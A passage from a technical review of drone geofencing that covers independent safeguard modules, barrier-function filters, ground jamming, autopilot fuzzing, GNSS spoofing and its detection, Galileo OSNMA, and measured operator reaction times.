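Another series tested how the drone responded at the boundaries. It followed a street for about 200 metres, at a height of 30 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second, on a route that led into a keep-out zone over an intersection. At the warning boundary it stopped and backed away. The autopilot then resumed the route, and the drone reached the boundary twice more, each time flying more slowly and getting closer to the zone. Finally, the team simulated an autopilot that did not respond to any command,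 including the warning. The drone flew on to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard triggered a landing that kept it out of the zone.

In many flights, the team landed the drone instead of cutting its power, to avoid wrecking aircraft. The failure test confirmed that Safeguard detected the danger and sent its signal without the autopilot's help. But a drone needs working motors to land, so the test could not confirm the distance *ε* for an unpowered fall. Young and colleagues wanted more data from real terminations, more types of aircraft, and flights in wind and over rough terrain. The prototype's hardware was built from ordinary commercial parts that had not yet been made rugged, so the software was the most reliable part of Safeguard.

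### Keeping the drone flying

Safeguard's last resort ends the flight and may destroy the drone. Other designs are meant to keep the aircraft flying inside the fence, which is harder.

At the University of Michigan in 2016, Stevens and Atkins, in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, proposed a separate module, again with its own sensors, processor and software. It sits between the part of the autopilot that chooses where to go and the part that controls the motors. If the drone is about to leave a keep-in zone, the module replaces the chosen destination in one of three ways:

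- Shared control removes only the part of the command that would cross the fence, so the pilot can still fly along it.
- Return to launch sends the drone home, which makes the intervention obvious but costs time and battery.
- Local loiter moves the drone a short way inward, to a tenth of the shortest distance between home and the fence in the simulation, and then gives control back.

Stevens and Atkins warn that under shared control a drone can seem unresponsive, and a pilot who doesn't know the fence is active may push harder on the controls. Under local loiter, a confused pilot or a waypoint outside the fence can send the drone back to the boundary in an endless loop. NASA's street test showed the same pattern of repeated approaches.

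The Michigan module had less authority than Safeguard because it relied on the autopilot's motor controller to carry out its commands and had no automatic landing or kill switch. The evidence for it is also weaker, since Stevens and Atkins tested it only in simulation. The simulated fence used the same position estimate as the autopilot, so the tests could not show what happens when the two disagree about the drone's position.

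Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, took on the harder case of an aircraft that cannot stop. A control barrier function gives each state of the aircraft a number *h*, which is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a geofence, *h* can simply be the distance to the fence. The controller must then obey the rule

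rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a constant that the designer chooses. The distance may shrink, but ever more slowly as the fence gets closer. With *γ* = 0.5 per second, a drone may approach at 10 metres per second from 20 metres away, at 5 from 10 metres and at 1 from 2 metres. In theory it never arrives. A filter compares each command with this rule and, if the command would break it, substitutes the nearest command that doesn't.

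This works directly if a command sets the drone's velocity. An aeroplane's controls change its acceleration and its rates of pitch and roll, which alter its path only later, so Molnar and colleagues added the closing speed to the function. In simulation, the resulting filter slowed the aircraft to a stop in front of the fence. This was a valid mathematical solution because the simplified model of the aircraft does not include stalling. The filter could not make the aircraft turn because the function had no term for rolling.

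A more complex function that includes the turn rate solved the problem. The simulated aircraft avoided another aircraft, turned at the fence and flew along it. A simpler alternative, which gives the existing flight controller a safe velocity to follow, also worked but needed stronger control movements.

The guarantee assumes that the aircraft can turn, climb and accelerate as hard as the filter commands. With the simulation's settings, the rule on distance and closing speed starts to restrict an aircraft flying straight at a fence at 161 metres per second when it is about 3.2 kilometres away. A level turn at a 30-degree bank needs about 4.6 kilometres at that speed, so an aircraft limited to that bank could not avoid the fence by turning alone. Molnar and colleagues tuned the settings to keep the commands reasonable, and say that simply capping the commands would lose the formal guarantee.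 They also tested the filter on a detailed model of the X-62, a modified F-16, but only for avoiding another aircraft.

### A fence enforced from the ground

Azeem, Tareen and Ullah (2026), in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing*, reported a test on real hardware of a geofence enforced by a ground station. A small module on a cheap quadcopter sent its GPS position over Wi-Fi. The station calculated the distance to the fence and, after a breach, jammed the drone's control link with radio noise.

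The delay from position to response was 1,033 milliseconds:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| GPS receiver, at one update a second | 1,000 ms |
| Serial connection on the drone | 18 ms |
| Wi-Fi | 12 ms |
| Boundary calculation | 3 ms |

In the delay of just over a second, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers just over 10 metres. A receiver with ten updates a second would cut the delay to about 133 milliseconds and the distance to 1.3 metres. Improving the software could save far less. Azeem and colleagues compare their delay with the 20 seconds that a drone at 50 metres per second takes to cross a 1-kilometre warning zone. But the system triggers jamming only when the drone reaches the fence, so a drone at that speed would be 52 metres past it before jamming began.

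The Wi-Fi link's range was limited to about 1 kilometre with a clear line of sight. A control law that gradually slows and lowers the drone as it nears the fence ran only in simulation, while the physical trials covered detection and jamming. Azeem and colleagues report that jamming disconnected the drone in 19 of 20 trials within 50 metres. In the other trial, the transmitter was switched off as a check. The response relies on a position from the drone's own GPS receiver, so a false position or a missing module would defeat it, although the researchers describe it as independent of the drone.

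Jamming also cuts the link the operator would use to correct the problem. What happens next depends on how the drone responds to losing that link. In the trial at 50 metres it landed, but a drone set to fly home or continue its route would do that instead.

### Permitted settings, unsafe flights

All these designs depend on the aircraft flying normally when it receives a sensible command. Researchers have used fuzzing to test whether this holds for PX4 and ArduPilot. They run the software thousands of times in a simulator with varied inputs and look for runs that go wrong.

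Both autopilots have many settings, and some combinations of permitted values make flight unstable. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) presents LGDFuzzer, a tool that searches for these combinations. There are too many combinations to try them all. An alternative search took more than two hours to recommend safe ranges for six settings, and its running time grew exponentially as the number of settings rose towards 20. LGDFuzzer's running time hardly changed as settings were added, because it uses a trained model to predict how a combination will affect the flight.

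One combination of settings made a simulated drone fly away from a simple circular route. According to the paper, if nobody corrects such a configuration in time, even manual control cannot restore stability. In another case, loading a bad configuration during a mission caused a crash. The autopilot warns about some bad settings while the operator prepares the drone for take-off, the only stage with no time limit for correcting them.

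*RouthSearch* (2025) examines the gains, the numbers that set how strongly the autopilot corrects an error. If a gain is too high, the drone can overshoot and oscillate. PX4 and ArduPilot lacked adequate safety checks on these values, and testing one set in a simulator takes hundreds of seconds. The paper's tool works out valid ranges for eight flight modes. It also found logic faults in the modes for braking, returning and holding position, and the developers acknowledged one of these faults.

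An ordinary geofence relies on the drone's ability to brake, return and hold position. With bad control gains, the software can detect a breach correctly and order a hold that the drone cannot perform. A better fence or a quick operator does not help much then, and the only option left is to terminate the flight. It makes more sense to catch the bad value before take-off, and *RisConFix* (2025) goes further by using a language model to repair risky configurations automatically.

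### Logic faults

Some faults arise not from settings but from conflicts between parts of the program that each do what their programmer intended. These faults are hard to find automatically because the software doesn't crash, and a testing tool needs a description of what the drone should have done.

An earlier tool, PGFuzz, needed experts to write formal rules, such as "after a breach, the drone must enter return mode". *Mission (Im)possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the experts with language models. One AI agent reads the code and suggests possible faults, another writes and runs a simulator test for each, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour. None of four models found a known fault when given complete source files, but GPT-5.4 found it every time when given only the relevant passages.

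The agents proposed 428 faults in PX4 and ArduPilot. Liang and colleagues set aside 235 because confirming them required equipment the simulator lacked, such as cameras and grippers. Of the remaining 193, the log-reading agent rejected 46 and two human experts rejected another 40. Merging duplicates left 105 previously unknown faults.

| Type of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor handling of command inputs | 57 | The autopilot accepts an impossible radius for a circular fence |
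| Departure from the communication standard | 11 | The autopilot reads a value as a compass heading when the standard gives it another meaning |
| Parts of the software out of step | 29 | A pause command changes the mode but the drone flies on |
| Safeguards not applied | 8 | A command sends the drone towards restricted airspace without a fence check |

The true number is probably higher. In a separate trial of 25 faulty and 25 normal flights, the log-reading agent missed six of the faulty flights and wrongly flagged three of the normal ones.

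The table sorts faults by cause, so those that affect geofences appear in more than one row. An impossible radius can weaken a keep-out zone, or create a keep-in zone that no drone could satisfy. Another fault is that PX4 checks a route against the fence when the operator uploads the route, but does not reliably check it again when someone adds a keep-out zone in flight. If an operator drew a zone around a rescue helicopter, for example, they would see PX4 accept it, but the drone could continue along its old route into the zone.

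That operator gets no alarm. The pause fault is similar. The drone switches to Hold mode, as the operator asked, but keeps flying towards the next waypoint, and the only sign of trouble is that its symbol on the map is still moving.

### When the software ignores the pilot

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) directly tested human override of Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system from the University of Notre Dame that runs on top of PX4. Their tool SaFUZZ simulated flights in which a pilot changed mode at different moments, sometimes just after a breach or with noise in the GPS signal.

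Of 11,160 tests run over 248 hours, 77 failed. The failures had 11 distinct causes, of which three were mistakes in the test's own rules and eight were real problems. Of the eight real problems, one was a fault in PX4 and the others were in how the two layers of software worked together. The developers had found and fixed only one of the eight in the previous 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

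Some failures depended on when the simulated pilot tried to take control, a pattern the developers had not known about. The software ignored the command in all 20 runs when it came within the first second of the take-off phase, in 65 per cent of runs when it came between 1 and 5 seconds, and in none after 5 seconds.

Three of the problems arose after a geofence breach. When the simulated pilot handed control back to the mission software during an automatic landing, the drone flew jerkily because that software used an outdated target. During an automatic return, the pilot's switch to manual control did not take effect until the drone had landed. When the fence was set only to warn, the switch had no effect. This last problem is the most serious, because a fence that only warns relies entirely on the pilot to correct the breach.

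The team then tried to reproduce six of the eight problems on a real six-rotor drone. Four occurred again. The two that did not were those in which the drone ignored the pilot after a breach. These may be products of the simulator or may depend on timing that a few flights did not reproduce. Even in simulation, only 11 of the 1,080 tests that involved a geofence failed.

A rare failure of this kind causes a longer delay than an ordinary slow response. After noticing the breach, understanding it, deciding and acting, the operator must notice that nothing has changed, work out whether the link, the switch or the software has failed, and find another control, while the drone continues on its course.

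## Experiments with false and missing position signals

Even fence software that works perfectly gives a wrong answer if the position it checks is wrong. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and most civil signals carry no proof of where they came from. Spoofing is sending false signals that make a receiver compute a wrong position. Jamming is drowning out the real signals with radio noise so that the receiver cannot compute a position. Spoofing is considerably harder to detect than jamming because a spoofed receiver still appears to work, according to *Experimental Evaluation of GNSS Receiver Vulnerability to Spoofing and Jamming*.

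### A fence that stays quiet

Suppose a drone hovers 60 metres inside the eastern edge of its keep-in zone, and false signals start to move its reported position west by half a metre each second. The autopilot corrects for this apparent drift by flying east at the same speed. The reported distance to the fence stays at 60 metres, but the true distance after *t* seconds is 60 − 0.5*t* metres.

| Time | Reported distance to fence | True distance to fence | Fence alarm |
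|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m inside | 60 m inside | None |
| 60 s | 60 m inside | 30 m inside | None |
| 120 s | 60 m inside | 0 m | None |
| 180 s | 60 m inside | 30 m outside | None |

The operator's map uses the same reported position, so the drone's symbol stands still. An inner fence gives no warning either. With no sign of trouble from either one, the operator has no available time to step in.

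A drone flying a route can cross the boundary at full speed. If it is set to turn 30 metres before the fence but its reported position lags 40 metres behind its true one, it starts turning 10 metres outside the fence.

In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) simulated drones running ArduPilot's real software. A slowly growing false shift in the GNSS position moved one drone 5.6 metres while its telemetry showed no movement, and none of the autopilot's built-in alarms went off. In a larger test, a shift growing by 20 centimetres a second moved eight drones about 10 metres, and no built-in alarm went off on any drone in 20 runs. An alarm did go off when the false signal stopped abruptly and the position jumped. PX4 behaved similarly in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025). Its position estimate stayed close to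 the true position at first, then followed the false readings away from it.

### A fence that triggers without a breach

The opposite error, in which false signals place the drone outside the fence while it is still inside, can cause a real breach. Suppose a keep-in zone extends 200 metres east and 100 metres west of the home point. The drone is 100 metres east of home, but false signals place it 220 metres east. The fence triggers a return, and the drone tries to reach home by flying 220 metres west. If the position error stays constant, the drone stops 120 metres west of home, 20 metres outside the zone. If the fence is set to terminate the flight instead, a working drone falls inside its permitted area.

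DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* warns that a corrupted position can trigger a fence, and points to a PX4 setting that controls whether the fence uses the raw satellite position or the autopilot's combined estimate. The combined estimate can smooth out a brief jump, but both will be wrong if the autopilot accepts a false signal. The operator then sees a believable breach on the map and has good reason to let the drone continue its return.

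### The White Sands test

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team spoofed a drone outdoors at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone that weighs about 4.5 kilograms and is similar to those police use. It hovered 15 to 18 metres up, about 620 metres from the transmitter.

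The false signals took over the drone's receiver immediately. The team then made the drone appear to be rising, and its autopilot responded by diving. A safety pilot took manual control of the drone when it was about 3 metres above the ground, Humphreys told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives a month later. The receiver had a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the others, but the check failed because the false signals were all consistent with each other.

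The dive was possible because the Hornet's software took the drone's height from an altimeter and ignored the satellite height, but still used the satellite reading of vertical speed to predict height between altimeter updates. In a GPS World letter titled *Using One Part of GPS, Ignoring Another*, the navigation engineer James Farrell pointed out that a command from the control station could have turned this input off, and concluded that "the sky is not falling". Turning it off would counter the vertical attack, but a geofence depends mostly on horizontal position, for which the Hornet had no sensor comparable to the altimeter.

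The drone industry's trade association told the same hearing that spoofing a low, hovering drone with minimal safeguards was much easier than spoofing one in real conditions. *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2012), an announcement of the tests, also described the drone as unprotected and the conditions as ideal. Shepard and colleagues reported that the drone was configured as the maker sold it, so a customer would also have received an unprotected drone.

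The safety pilot was ready for trouble and could see the aircraft. An operator with only a map would have seen just the corrupted position estimate, and would have needed to doubt it within a few seconds.

In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) distinguished capturing a drone from controlling it. An attacker captures a drone by gaining the ability to set its estimate of its own position and speed, and controls it by using that ability to steer the real aircraft. In the field, the team achieved only rudimentary control. Steering is hard because the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within about a metre in real time. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, which spoofed DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber, also treats controlling a drone without crashing it as the main challenge. This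 difficulty does little to protect geofences, because pushing a drone over a nearby boundary takes much less precision than landing it at a chosen spot.

### When the position disappears

Jamming is easier to notice, but it can leave the operator with fewer useful commands. According to DroneXL, a drone typically first loses the ability to hold position and brake automatically, then falls back on cameras if it has them. If the cameras fail too, it can only keep itself level.

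Drones made by DJI, the Chinese manufacturer, then enter a mode in which they drift with the wind. This mode starts after about 3 to 11 seconds, depending on the model. In an 8-metre-per-second wind, a drifting drone can cross a 60-metre buffer in 7.5 seconds, before an operator who needs 10 seconds can respond.

Downward cameras can prevent the drift, but on DJI's enterprise drones they work only from about 0.5 to 30 metres above the ground, so a survey drone at 100 metres is too high to use them. They also need adequate light and a surface with visible texture, so they do not work over water, snow or plain pavement.

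Without its own position, a drone cannot use its stored home point to return. DJI warns that a drone told to return in these conditions may drift and land wherever it is. The recommended response is to keep the drone in sight, not press the return button, and fly it low by hand and land, but an operator flying beyond visual line of sight cannot keep it in sight.

By default, ArduPilot lands the drone when it loses confidence in its position. A newer option lets the drone keep flying on its motion sensors alone, but ArduPilot's documentation gives 10 to 30 seconds as the realistic limit. At 10 metres per second, the drone would cover 100 to 300 metres in that time, which may be enough to leave a small jammed area but not to return from a distant inspection site.

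A drone that lands without a position signal may still drift outside its geofence. Descending from 60 metres at 3 metres per second takes 20 seconds, and an 8-metre-per-second wind could carry the drone up to 160 metres in that time.

### Checking against motion sensors and other satellites

A spoofed drone needs a second source of position or movement data to detect the error. Nearly every drone has motion sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. The autopilot can use their readings to predict the drone's position and reject a satellite position that is too far from the prediction.

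These checks quickly detect a sudden jump in position. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that they can fail to detect a slow drift for a long time. Cheap motion sensors also drift, and a slow attack looks much like that drift. Humphreys estimated in the 2012 testimony that a small drone might not detect a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, while a larger aircraft with better sensors might only miss one of up to 0.1. The resulting position error is ½*at*², so after 10 seconds it is 25 metres for the small drone and 5 metres for the larger aircraft.

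Adding up small disagreements over time works better than judging each one separately. Park and Yoo built a monitor that did this with ArduPilot's records. It detected the attack in all 20 of the 90-second flights at each drift rate tested, down to 2 centimetres per second. However, it also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal flights, and it ran after the flights instead of on board. Such a monitor can detect a false position but cannot supply the true one.

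*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that most defences for single drones disregard false shifts of up to 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors look the same. EASA's default allowance for satellite positioning error is 3 metres, so a 10-metre shift would exceed it by 7 metres. In EASA's example of a multicopter flying at 10 metres per second, those 7 metres would take up most of the 10 metres allowed for a one-second reaction.

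Receivers can also compare signals from several satellite systems, such as GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. If someone falsifies only one system's signals, a mismatch can appear at the next position update. The comparison never raises an alarm if the false signals imitate all the systems consistently, and laboratory signal generators can produce all four systems' signals at once. Using more systems also gives little protection against a jammer that covers all their frequencies.

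### Galileo's authenticated data

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025, provides a way to check that satellite data is genuine. The satellites add a digital code to their messages and later publish the key needed to check it, so nobody can use the key to forge a message in advance.

The delayed key makes the check slow. Galileo sends its data in 30-second blocks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* that the code for one block normally arrives in the next block, and the key in the one after that. A receiver may therefore wait up to a minute after a block ends to verify its contents. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 600 metres in a minute. A receiver can reduce this exposure by navigating only with data it has already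 verified.

OSNMA authenticates the message in each signal but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. A false delay of one ten-millionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres, even if the message is genuine. Authentication also depends on the receiver's own clock, and Wang and colleagues found that four receivers with OSNMA could accept false positions if an attacker had also falsified that clock.

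The service's operators say in *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2026) that OSNMA "does not prevent spoofing or offer protection against jamming", though it helps a receiver identify false data. Newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a recording device with OSNMA since December 2025, but the Centre lists drone navigation among the uses still emerging. *Experimental Assessment of OSNMA-Enabled GNSS Positioning in Interference-Affected RF Environments* cites a four-day study in southern Finland in which a fixed receiver under open sky could compute authenticated positions 99.74 per cent of the time.

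A second service will authenticate the signal used to measure distance. Internal testing began on 3 December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). The roadmap in Fernandez Hernandez's *Galileo OSNMA* (2025) puts initial service after 2027, along with authentication of GPS data through Galileo. Until then, a drone needs another way to detect a genuine message that arrives at a false time.

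### Checking against a camera

A drone can estimate its path without satellites by combining motion sensors with a camera that measures how the ground moves beneath it, but small errors accumulate. *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the camera-based position was more than 10 metres off after about 130 to 150 seconds.

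Drones therefore use satellite positions to correct the camera estimate, which a spoofer can exploit. If the software accepts a false position and corrects the camera estimate to match, the two sources agree again and the evidence of the attack disappears. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by quarantining each satellite position for several seconds before using it.

During the quarantine, a detector adds up the disagreements between the satellite and camera positions:

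*s*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *s*<sub>old</sub> + *d* − *κ*)

Here *d* is the latest disagreement, scaled by the expected error, and *κ* is an allowance for normal noise. The detector raises an alarm when *s* reaches a threshold. For a 10-second quarantine, the allowance is 17 and the threshold is 15. Each reading of 20 then adds 3 to *s*, so five in a row trigger an alarm.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 attacks for each combination of quarantine and drift rate. Each time in the table runs from the start of the attack to the earliest satellite position that the detector retrospectively marked as false. The alarm came about 0.6 seconds after that point on average.

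| Quarantine | Drift of 0.5 m/s | Drift of 1 m/s | Drift of 3 m/s | Typical position error without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No effective detection | No effective detection | No effective detection | 0.5 m |
| 5 s | 0% | 100%, 3.6 s | 100%, 1.1 s | 1.0 m |
| 10 s | 96%, 8.6 s | 100%, 4.1 s | 100%, 1.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 15 s | 100%, 10.1 s | 100%, 4.5 s | 100%, 1.3 s | 1.9 m |

With the 10-second quarantine, the false position was about 5 metres off when the alarm came, whatever the drift rate. By then, a drone with an ordinary autopilot could already have flown most of that distance. With the quarantine, most alarms came before any false position had affected the drone's estimate, so the detection delay used up little or none of the buffer. But the quarantine also made the position estimate less accurate in normal flight.

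False alarms limit how long the quarantine can be. About 3 per cent of attack-free runs had a false alarm at the recommended settings, and 10 to 20 per cent did when the quarantine was 20 seconds or longer. The attack flights lasted about two minutes. If the attack-free runs were as long, a 20-minute flight would have roughly a one-in-four chance of a false alarm even at the 3 per cent rate. Each false alarm might needlessly end a flight or lead the operator to ignore later warnings.

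A bench test on real drone hardware showed the same pattern. With a 10-second quarantine, the detector raised the alarm about 9 seconds after a drift of 0.5 metres per second began. With a 5-second quarantine, it missed the same drift, and the drone's position estimate followed the false position. The drone was stationary throughout, so the test could not show how the autopilot would have responded in flight.

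Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee it will detect an attack if the drift is slow enough. A drift of 0.2 metres per second, slower than any they tested, adds up to 60 metres in five minutes. Darkness, blurred images and repetitive ground can also make the camera estimate inaccurate or make it look as though someone is spoofing the satellite signals.

Landmarks at known coordinates avoid the accumulated error, much as Safeguard's ground transmitters do. In Park and Yoo's simulation, a camera tracked a drone's true position to within 4 to 7 centimetres, but only within about 4 metres of the landmark area. The slowest drift that a landmark check can detect is ideally

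*v*\* = 2*γ* / (1 − *t*<sub>s</sub>/*T*)

where *γ* is the fastest rate at which the landmark system's own position might drift, *t*<sub>s</sub> is the time when the attack starts and *T* is the length of the flight. For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through, this is 2.67*γ*. The simulated detector came close to that, with another 1.3 centimetres per second for measurement noise. If the landmark system can drift by 1 centimetre per second, an attack at just under 4 centimetres per second escapes detection, but it moves the drone only about 2.4 metres in the remaining 60 seconds of an 80-second flight.

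Drones in a group can share an independent position reference. Comparing their positions only with each other doesn't help if false signals shift them all equally, because the distances between those positions stay the same. In Park and Yoo's eight-drone test, four drones had an independent reference. The software used it, along with measured distances between the drones, to locate the other four to within 0.39 metres despite 10 metres of false drift.

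There is less evidence from open-air trials. GPS Daily's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* reports that Jammertest, an annual trial in Norway, drew 360 participants from 120 organisations in 2025. One of these organisations, the autopilot maker UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía, states in Defense Advancement's *UAV Flight Control Demonstrates Resilience Under Electronic Warfare at Jammertest 2025* that its drone with camera-based navigation stayed stable and continued its mission in every jamming and spoofing scenario. A geofence requires a drone to stay within a few metres of its true route, which is a stronger result than stable flight.

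### What an operator can do with the alarm

A person can also make the camera check. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes comparing the drone's pictures with its reported coordinates as one of the easier ways to detect spoofing, although a replayed video could defeat it. An operator has good evidence of a false position if a road slides slowly across the picture while the map shows a stationary drone, but they have to be watching both to notice.

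Slow spoofing leaves the operator plenty of time once an alarm sounds. In the example of the drone hovering 60 metres from its fence, an alarm after 9 seconds would leave 111 seconds before the breach. But Hold, Return and PX4's usual manual mode would all still use the false position. The operator has to land, choose a mode that ignores satellites or switch to camera-based navigation. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, camera-based navigation stayed within about 10 metres for roughly two minutes.

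The operator has no such margin when a drone is flying towards the fence at 15 metres per second. With the 60-metre buffer calculated earlier, the operator has about 2 seconds before braking must start, and even the fastest detection in Zhang and colleagues' tests would take most of that time. In that case the software has to reject the false position and stop the drone without waiting for the operator.

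## How long people take to notice, decide and act

In NASA's simulators, professional drone pilots took 8 to 10 seconds on average to respond to an urgent alert with a command, and 18 to 27 seconds when the alert left them more time. If a drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards a geofence 60 metres away, an operator has about 2 seconds to start braking for it to stop before the boundary.

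These trials concern avoiding other aircraft, but the task resembles holding a geofence. The pilot must keep a set distance from other traffic, in effect a keep-out zone that moves with each aircraft. Software predicts when the drone will enter that zone and raises an alert, then the pilot chooses a manoeuvre and sends it from a ground station. Unlike most geofenced drones, these aircraft are large. Their pilots typically steer by entering a new heading or height, and are supposed to ask an air traffic controller for permission unless the danger is imminent. A pause button on a small drone should reduce the time needed to send the command, but not the time needed to notice or understand the problem.

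### First input and finished command

In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues timed 12 military pilots of the RQ-4, a large reconnaissance drone, as they flew a simulated MQ-9 Reaper. Each pilot flew four 37-minute missions, each with a different display, while answering chat messages and dealing with simulated faults. Together they responded to 261 alerts, which could appear up to 70 seconds before the drone came too close to another aircraft.

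The pilots first touched the controls after 19 seconds on average. They sent their final command after an average of 34.0 seconds with displays that suggested a manoeuvre and 41.8 seconds with basic displays. The paper gives the difference as 13.79 seconds, but its own averages are 7.79 seconds apart. Measuring only the time to the first input would have missed about half of the full response time. With 12 pilots, the reported standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 seconds imply that one pilot's average typically differed from the group's by about 12 seconds.

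*SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016) compares average response times in three NASA trials. Each range in the table covers the averages for four displays.

| Trial and alert | Alert to first input | First input to first command sent | Alert to first command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, one alert for any conflict up to about 70 s away | 6.5–8.5 s | 2.2–8.8 s | 9.9–16.3 s |
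| Second trial, "corrective" alert (25–75 s left) | 9.6–20.7 s | 6.3–9.9 s | 18.3–27.0 s |
| Second trial, "warning" alert (25 s or less left) | 3.8–4.8 s | 4.2–6.1 s | 7.7–10.4 s |
| Third trial, sudden conflict, no warning alert | 6.9 s | 5.6 s | 11.6 s |
| Third trial, sudden conflict, with warning alert | 3.9 s | 3.6 s | 7.0 s |

For the second trial, NASA split the alert into two levels. A corrective alert, spoken as "Traffic, Separate", meant the pilot still had time to plan, and a warning, spoken as "Traffic, Maneuver Now", meant they did not. Pilots obtained the controller's approval before 65 per cent of manoeuvres after a corrective alert, but before only 23 per cent after a warning. A response time measured when someone has a minute to spare is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same person can act in an emergency.

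In the third trial, some simulated aircraft suddenly accelerated towards the drone and left the pilot at most 10 seconds. Pilots with the alert sent a command after 7.0 seconds on average, but 99 per cent of all these encounters ended with the aircraft too close, because the drone had almost no time to turn. The alert still cut the average time spent too close from 22.1 to 19.0 seconds. NASA changed the simulator during that week, so Fern did not test the differences for statistical significance. The pilots also had no busy radio channel or other duties, which probably made them faster than they would be at work.

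### Fast responses that fail

Pilots can respond quickly and still respond wrongly. In the first trial, slow responses caused 79 per cent of the separation losses that NASA attributed to the pilot. In the second, which had the urgent warning, they caused only 13 per cent. Inadequate manoeuvres caused 57 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent happened because pilots avoided the other aircraft but then returned to their route too soon. Losses were also somewhat rarer in the second trial, but the displays had changed too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the warning alone.

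The early returns resemble what happened in NASA's street test of Safeguard, where the autopilot repeatedly approached the boundary. An operator who pauses a drone at a fence has corrected the breach only if the next command doesn't cause another.

*Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) measured how warning time affects pilots' ability to keep drones separated from other aircraft. Sixteen US military pilots, averaging 1,100 hours flying drones, each flew four missions with the same two alert levels. They lost separation in 36 of 60 encounters with less than 10 seconds of warning, and in 4 of 15 with 10 to 20 seconds. Beyond 20 seconds, extra time made little difference to the overall rate of loss.

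Even with enough time, pilots made worse choices when their display gave them less information. Given 70 to 80 seconds, they lost separation in 9 of 36 encounters when the screen showed only the traffic and the alerts, and in 8 of 96 with the three displays that also showed which headings and heights were safe.

Following guidance promptly isn't always enough either. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) reports computer simulations in which drones could swing back and forth without ever passing each other. This depended on the geometry and the assumed pilot behaviour.

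### The pilot model behind the standard

The detect-and-avoid standard from RTCA, a US body that develops guidance for aviation equipment, made the remote pilot responsible for avoiding traffic. A safety analysis of such a system requires millions of simulated encounters, far too many for real pilots to fly. Guendel, Kuffner and Maki (2017) therefore built a mathematical model at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to stand in for them, based on experiments with 26, 27 and 50 pilots. They describe it in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*.

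The model draws each delay at random. Noticing an alert and forming a plan takes 5 seconds on average, and entering and sending the command takes 3. Contacting the controller adds an average of 11 seconds, based on recordings of radio calls in a NASA trial. The model skips this step after a warning, so the total averages 8 seconds for a warning and 19 for a corrective alert, close to NASA's measurements.

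The 5-second and 3-second delays follow exponential distributions, in which short delays are common but a few are very long. If the two are independent, the share of responses to a warning that take longer than *t* seconds is

2.5*e*<sup>−*t*/5</sup> − 1.5*e*<sup>−*t*/3</sup>

Half of the modelled responses finish within about 6.6 seconds, 95 per cent within 19 seconds and 99 per cent within 28 seconds.

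In the second experiment, the measured delay before planning ended averaged 3.9 seconds. Guendel and colleagues used 5 seconds instead because the participants knew their task was to avoid traffic and may have been ready to react. Participants were also slower when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. In the first experiment they took 8.6 seconds rather than 4.4, and in the second 4.5 rather than 3.6. Changes in height are harder to see on a map than changes in direction. An operator may therefore be slower to notice a drone rising through its height limit than one drifting sideways across a fence.

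The model's total was fairly close, with 34 predicted losses of separation against the pilots' 38, but this comparison used the same experiment that had supplied most of the model's settings. Its predictions were too optimistic in two of the 18 encounters and too pessimistic in one. The model covers only one other aircraft at a time and leaves out early returns to the route. It also omits operators who have left the desk or missed the alert, so its longest delays are probably too short for everyday operations.

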